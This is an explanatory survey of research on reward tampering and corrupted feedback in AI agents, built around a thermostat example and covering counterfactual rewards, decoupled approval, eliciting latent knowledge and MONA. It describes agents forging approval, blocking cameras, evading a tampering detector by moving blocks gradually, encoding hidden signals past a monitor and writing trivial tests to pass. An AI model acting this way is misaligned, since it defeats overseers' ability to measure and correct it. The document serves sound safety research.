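Suppose a thermostat assigns equal probability to the occupants wanting 60 degrees or 70, and people state their preference correctly 90% of the time. If it asks them, its belief in 60 will go to 90% or 10% with equal probability, which averages 50%. If it forges a message asking for 60, its belief stays at 50%, because it knows it would have written the message whatever the occupants wanted. A separate reward model that treated every message as genuine would raise its probability of 60 to 90%. If 60 were easier to maintain, the thermostat could exploit that model by forging messages, but it gains nothing by doing so when it relies on its own beliefs.

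The main drawbacks are practical, since exact Bayesian reasoning is often intractable and engineers prefer to build systems from separate parts. The designers must also specify how feedback depends on what people want, including when someone may have tampered with the feedback. The agent never directly observes what people want, so experience may not reveal a mistake in this specification.

A corruption test keeps the reward model separate but restricts the agent's plans. The agent may carry out a plan only if, for every possible reward function, its expectation of the reward model's belief after the plan equals the model's present belief. It may ask the occupants, because the expected belief in 60 stays at 50%. Forging a message fails the test because it raises the expected belief to 90%.

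The test can also rule out honest plans. Suppose the thermostat has overheard the occupants and is sure they want 70, but the reward model has not learned this. If the thermostat asks them, the model's expected belief in 70 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the plan fails even though it would teach the model the truth. In some cases no plan may pass. Comparing each plan with a default plan instead of the present belief can help. If the default is to ask the occupants, then asking passes the test. Both the agent and the reward model still have to be Bayesian reasoners.

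The agent can instead use **counterfactual rewards**, judging its plans by the feedback it would have received under a fixed default policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an envelope. If the agent's goal is to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If its goal is to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note gives no information about what would have been there otherwise.

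This design does not require a Bayesian reward model, but the agent has to reason about events that never happened. In principle, it must simulate the default feedback and retrain the reward model on it at every step. It also can't ask people for the information it needs, and gets that information only if the default policy would have produced it. Everitt and Hutter suggest a random or knowledge-seeking default policy, which would encounter a wider range of situations.

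### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong and colleagues ask more generally when an agent can influence what it learns about its own goal. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the world determines which reward function is right and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about the world. The integrated Bayesian learner and the counterfactual reward both fit this definition. A process meets the weaker condition of being unriggable if the agent's actions do not change the reward function it will learn on average.

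Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever the parent says. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals that answer. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

In a gridworld version, money is worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer defines the right career. Armstrong and colleagues compared two agents. The first learned from whichever parent it asked first, and the second used a counterfactual reward with a default policy of asking the mother.

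| What the parents would say | Behaviour of the ordinary agent | True reward, ordinary agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent detours to hear an answer it can already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. Going straight to the money would be better for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best-scoring agent chooses a plan that is certain to be worse according to all of them.

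In the second case, the agent avoids asking the question. Until it asks, its reward function remains an equal mix of the banker and doctor reward functions, so it values taking the money at 4.9. Another system with the same flaw might block people's feedback before they could give it.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded for losing. The two goals are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier. A corruption test that compared only average beliefs would miss the swap.

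Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a serious problem for human-in-the-loop designs, which rely on people to make such modifications. An uninfluenceable process avoids this problem, but its designers have to decide in advance what counts as evidence. In the career example, they would have to define "asking" and "parent".

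### Can the occupants still correct the thermostat?

A remedy for data corruption is of limited use if it prevents people from correcting observation corruption. Suppose the thermostat cannot tamper with the occupants' feedback, and the reward model does not yet reflect their dislike of the lamp. The designs then differ in whether the thermostat avoids the lamp before anyone complains, and whether it stops using the lamp after a complaint.

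| Design | Before any complaint | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Slower reward model | Weaker deterrent | The lamp keeps its reward for longer |
| Stationary reward | No deterrent | The lamp loses its reward |
| Integrated Bayesian learner | Avoids the lamp if it already believes people would object | The lamp loses value, unless the agent dismisses the complaint as uninformative |
| Corruption test | Rules out the lamp if the agent can predict the complaint | The lamp loses its reward |
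| Counterfactual reward | Avoids the lamp only if the default policy would have drawn the objection | The complaint counts only as evidence of what people would have said |

The integrated Bayesian learner preserves the most human influence. It may avoid stealing the lamp even if nobody would notice, because it judges the plan by what it thinks people want rather than by the complaints it expects. An agent with a dynamic reward function and a separate reward model lacks this reason to avoid a secret theft.

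The corruption test deters the thermostat more crudely. It rules out plans that shift the reward model's expected beliefs, whether through a predictable complaint or a forged message. It would also rule out a harmless experiment if the agent could predict what people would learn from it and then say.

A counterfactual reward most clearly weakens the human's influence. If the default policy only runs the heater, the simulated occupants never see the lamp, so they don't complain about it. Even if the real occupants complain every day, the reward doesn't change unless their complaints show that they would also have objected to the lamp under the default policy.

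### Feedback about other situations

These designs remove a motive for corrupting the data, but they do not ensure that the agent learns the truth from data that is already corrupt. Everitt and colleagues studied that problem in their 2017 work on corrupted rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower. The water may have short-circuited its reward sensor, or the shower's reward may be genuine and the reward for baking cakes false.

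If any reward may be corrupt, the robot can't find out which ones are. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, but corruption makes the observed rewards exactly the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other.

Bayesian reasoning does not solve this. Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are common. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can still lose 1 − 1/N per step in the long run, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, the loss is 0.999 out of a possible 1. An integrated Bayesian learner that receives only a reward signal has the same weakness, even though it has no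 incentive to deceive itself.

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the water can affect what it learns. With decoupled feedback, an agent receives feedback about situations other than the one it is currently in. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless, and the water would not affect this report.

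Suppose that the agent receives corrupt reports in at most q states and accurate reports everywhere else. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- It can receive a report about the state from somewhere known to be safe.
- It can receive reports about the state from more than 2q different states.

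Under the second condition, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q reports are wrong and all the others agree. With ten corrupt states, 21 reports are enough. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The average loss per step then tends to zero for an agent that maximises expected true reward.

Everitt and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback by this standard. An ordinary reward signal fails if there is any corruption, because the agent learns about each state's reward only from that state. Stories can meet the second condition because they can describe almost any situation and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations can meet the first if the agent receives them back in the laboratory.

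Watching what a person does is less reliable, because each action mainly reveals how the person ranks the situations that could come next. In one counterexample with two states, the agent always misperceives the person's action in the second state and concludes that they want to stay when they are trying to leave. Nothing the agent sees in the first state contradicts this, so it stays in the wrong state forever.

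The recovery result also depends on the limit q. A broken sensor in the shower corrupts only what the robot receives there, but AIgov's forged preferences stay in the database whatever AIgov turns to next. If one trick corrupts the reports in most states, the majority is wrong.

Everitt and Hutter still rely on decoupled feedback in all their recommended designs, mainly to counter the indirect incentive. If the data already contains low scores for the self-reinforcing action and for what follows it, the agent may never try the action, or may stop after one attempt. But they point out that one can always define a more damaging action that overwrites those scores too, and they leave open how rich the feedback must be to prevent this.

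### Experiments with feedback that an agent can move

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world without such a channel. It stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later readings.

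In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Kumar and colleagues report that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent went straight to the blocks, carried them away and ignored the apples.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy in this world. It uses approval, a score for how good an action is given all its consequences. Because the supervisor considers the future consequences, the agent only has to maximise approval at the present step. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval.

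To see why this works, suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The agent works half the time and tampers the other half.

- If it asks about the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering.
- If it asks about an independently drawn action, each score is inflated by 10 half the time. Working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours working.

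In the policy-gradient version, the update is the received score times ∇log π(k | s), where k is the action the agent asked about. The inflation depends on the action taken, not on k, so its average contribution to the update is the average inflation times the average of ∇log π(k | s). The second average is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

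| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

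The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reduced tampering to the same level. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning, however, came from approval itself. An agent that maximised approval one step at a time did not seek out the blocks, and tampered only when collecting apples brought it close to them. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering.

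The approval agents also had an advantage in the comparison of returns, because their approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. This was like having a supervisor who knew which action was best. Each agent's average return comes from two training runs, although results varied little between runs except for the ordinary agent.

The detector's failure illustrates the weakness of punishing tampering without removing the incentive for it. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that it had not been trained on. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with decoupling, so that the agent has no incentive to tamper in ways the detector misses.

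The guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every answer, so that the forgeries cancel out. But AIgov forges approval specifically for its own tampering, which Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandising action. Suppose that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. An agent that tampers with probability p then sees an average score of 10p for tampering and 1 for working, so training favours tampering only when p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect, but did not prove, that decoupling can succeed even if tampering doesn't affect every answer equally, as long as the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandising actions.

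Decoupled approval can preserve the supervisor's power to correct observation corruption, since they can give the lamp a low score when the thermostat has not switched it on. But the supervisor has to judge actions that the agent does not take, so they must predict the effects instead of observing them. If they do not realise that the lamp will warm the sensor, they may approve of it as a harmless way to light the room.

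## Can the agent be built so that corrupting observations gains it nothing?

Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies for observation corruption in the 2021 version of the paper that superseded Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report. Neither relies on a person to catch each trick. One computes the reward from the whole history of actions and observations, and the other from the agent's beliefs about the world. Both give the reward model information that is harder to hide with a fake observation, but somebody still has to train the model to interpret that information.

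### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues' proof that history-based rewards can work, described earlier, uses a function that gives reward only while the agent follows a rule that reliably does the task. The rule must be deterministic, meaning it always requires the same action after the same history. If the rule called for a random choice, the history would not show whether the agent had chosen at random or picked the action it preferred.

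In practice, people don't know the right reward rule in advance, so they have to train the reward function on examples. If each step allows two actions and two readings, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 steps, and people can label only a tiny share of them. The reward function must generalise to the rest, including the unusual histories that a reward-seeking agent looks for.

The people who provide the labels must also know which histories involve tampering, so history-based rewards can make human feedback more effective but do not replace it. They also do not protect the reward model itself, because the original model no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining history-based rewards with a method such as current-reward optimisation.

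### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed belief-based rewards, in which an agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. He arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. He wanted them to be happy, and he believed they were resting in the kitchen, although he could neither see nor hear them. Watching a film would show him invented events without changing what he believed about the dogs.

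In one of his two examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. Its value is set at random every four steps and stays fixed in between. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable's next value. It can observe the variable directly or use a delusion box to show itself any value it chooses.

| What the prediction has to match | Average score when watching | Average score with the box |
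|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an expected accuracy of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. It can do better by using the box to make every observation match its prediction, but only if its score depends on the observation. If the score depends on the variable instead, using the box reduces its predictions to guesses.

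The same change removes the thermostat's reason to use the lamp. If the thermostat understands why the lamp works, it expects a reading of 70 but still believes the room is at 50. With a reward based on its belief about the room, the lamp plan earns 0 over ten steps and the heater plan earns 7.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has given two examples, not a general proof. In both, the agent's actions have no effect on the environment's variables, so the agent needs its observations only for prediction. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he concedes that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer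 may shoot himself.

Everitt and colleagues define the idea more generally. A belief state Bₜ is a summary of the history that is sufficient for predicting what comes next:

P(future observations | history, policy) = P(future observations | Bₜ, policy).

The belief state Bₜ might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward is then R(Bₜ). The belief state holds everything the agent uses to plan, in a much shorter form than the full history. But it cannot contain more information than that history, so if a visitor secretly leaves a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor, its belief state may wrongly indicate that the room is warm.

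The belief state must also keep track of what people care about. On the diamond board, the agent can remove its fake diamonds by trying to add a fifth, and then it sees the real board again. A model trained to predict observations therefore predicts better if it keeps track of where the real diamond is. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could lose track of the real diamond without making worse predictions.

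### When the agent's model changes

The meaning of the numbers in a belief state depends on the model that produced them. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that both assign 90% probability to the same fact, but one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the thermostat's reward is the first number, which stands for "the room is warm". If further training reversed the order, the same reward function would reward a cold room.

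An agent that plans for changes to its model may try to prevent them, even if the new model would be more accurate. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans as if its current model will guide all its future actions has no incentive to influence its future models. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

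Human involvement can violate both conditions. Feedback changes the reward function, although Everitt and colleagues say designers can deal with this by adding current-reward optimisation. The condition about the model fails if people inspect the agent's beliefs and act on what they find. For example, if the occupants switched off the thermostat whenever its model represented a cold room, the thermostat could gain by altering the model.

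### Who teaches the reward model to read beliefs?

Hibbard assumed that designers could describe what they cared about, such as John Smith's health, and that an algorithm would find the matching part of the learned model. He did not explain how the algorithm would work. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can look for belief states that the function misinterprets.

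*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this gap into a research problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted pictures look good to people. One such plan lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. In the summary's words, the prediction model "knows" about the tampering, but nothing on camera reveals it. The task is to train a reporter that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

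People can train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. An honest reporter, which answers from what the model represents about the diamond, would do well in this training. So would a simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude and answers with that, because the two agree whenever the person is right. If the camera fools people in 2% of the training cases, a perfect simulator would even do better than the honest reporter, because it would match every label while the honest reporter would disagree with 2% of them.

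ARC, the research organisation that published the work, ran a competition for solutions and awarded $70,000 in the first round for proposals from eight people. The problem is still open. Friedl, Ward, Everitt and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that training only on feedback about an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

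The running example is an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same measurements but no record of sunshine, so they cannot check answers about sunshine. They can reward correct answers to the questions they can check. But an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluation would accept does as well on those questions as an honest agent, so training on them cannot favor the honest agent.

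The theorem rules out a guarantee, but training may still produce an honest agent. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine an agent's internal workings rather than only its behaviour.

For the thermostat, the difficulty is to train the reward model to judge whether the room is warm, rather than whether the occupants will think it is. If this works, labels from ordinary days could protect it against tricks that nobody has seen, with no adaptation lag. Otherwise, the occupants still have to discover each trick, and the agent will keep being rewarded for tricks that fool them.

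### Looking for tampering inside the model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether a model's internal knowledge could expose tampering. One of its four datasets turns the vault into short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements then check how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the printed list contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check and altered code makes the other two checks pass.

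A language model first learned to predict the measurements. Its training data included 5,000 simple programs whose measurements were always right and 20,000 others, 10% of which falsified all three measurements. The data did not identify which ones. The researchers then tried to turn the model into a detector that scored programs with a real diamond above those with a fake one.

One of their methods uses failed tampering as training data. If the three measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the model's internal activity in such cases, then applied it to programs where all three measurements looked good.

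The new methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but did not reach the best performance possible. The method based on failed tampering worked best on a dataset of stories about an AI that had to reach a profit target and sometimes planned to deceive auditors instead. None of the new methods helped much on a dataset of faulty programs that passed their tests. The researchers constructed the tampering themselves, so the results do not show how well the methods would work against an agent that had learned to tamper.

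A more skilful agent would leave less evidence for such a method to learn from. Suppose each attempt targets three sensors and fools each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. About 51% of attempts fool all three, and 48% fool only one or two, so the sensors disagree. If the agent fools each sensor 99% of the time, only about 3% of attempts produce a disagreement.

More recent work confirms that a model can register interference without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 language models by altering their answers partway through writing. Every model's predictions showed greater surprise after the change, but almost none of the models reported tampering. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The test altered text rather than a sensor, but the result shows why asking a model may fail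 to reveal interference it has registered.

Reading a model's internal activity avoids having to ask the model, but training can defeat this too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model will not reveal, and a model trained to evade that method. It recommends using the method as one signal among several in an audit.

Belief-based rewards face a similar risk. Everitt and colleagues' result covers an agent's incentives, not how training changes its network. If training for reward also alters the part of the network that holds the beliefs, it may reinforce any internal activity that the reward model wrongly scores as a warm room. Designers could reduce this risk by training that part only to predict observations.

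### Planning only one step ahead

Another approach leaves the observations and the reward model as they are, but stops the agent from planning for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

A MONA agent instead maximises

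reward now + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer understands how each step helps. The approval agents in the experiments with movable blocks followed a similar rule.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a small board, usually four tiles by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. Its intended task is to push in one box. It can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box, because the episode then continues until it can push both boxes into the hole.

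Suppose the honest plan takes 5 steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes 15. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the camera-blocking plan earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera.

The researchers set the approval for each action to the value of continuing with the intended plan from wherever the action left the agent. In this example, each step has a penalty of 0.01. An honest step leaves four more steps, worth 0.96, so it scores 0.95. A step in the wrong direction, towards blocking the camera, leaves six more steps, worth 0.94, so it scores 0.93. The MONA agent therefore takes the honest step, even if the overseer doesn't know that a box can block the camera.

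As this reasoning predicts, with accurate approval the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with long planning horizons blocked the camera. Neural networks trained with PPO behaved the same way. MONA also changed the behaviour of a network that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering that strategy.

The scores in the example differ by only 0.02, so small errors in the approval could reverse their order. With random errors added, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some planning horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. The agent could safely plan further ahead when blocking the view took more boxes. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest trick takes, so designers would have to choose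 the horizon cautiously.

MONA does not prevent tricks that earn reward in a single step, such as the thermostat switching on its lamp. The lamp earns 1 immediately, while the heater earns nothing at first. The thermostat will choose the heater only if the overseer's approval for it exceeds the approval for the lamp by more than 1. MONA is better suited to the four fake diamonds, because collecting them takes many moves and earns nothing until the agent reaches the goal area. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be.

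The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the decision that earned reward. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to detect. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when approval was based on the score of a decision made by a frozen model.

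This finding conflicts with the case for hindsight ratings. Rating an action after its outcome is known stops a chatbot from earning praise for false promises, but it can also reward a trick that works for reasons the overseer does not understand. In Everitt and Hutter's argument, people also correct the agent after they see what it has done. The occupants complain about the lamp once they are cold, whereas a MONA overseer has to judge the lamp by its likely effects.

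The restriction can also reduce performance when the measured reward is accurate, because a lower reward then means worse work. The reward was inaccurate in a programming task where the agent wrote its own tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write the same trivial test ten times and a program that passed it. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on tests it had not written.

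If the overseer's approval reflects the value of an expert's policy, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, but it may never learn strategies that the expert cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its Move 37 first looked like a blunder to top players, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for current systems because people could still detect and correct most of the systems' tricks. They proposed it for more capable agents whose tricks people might no longer be able to recognise.
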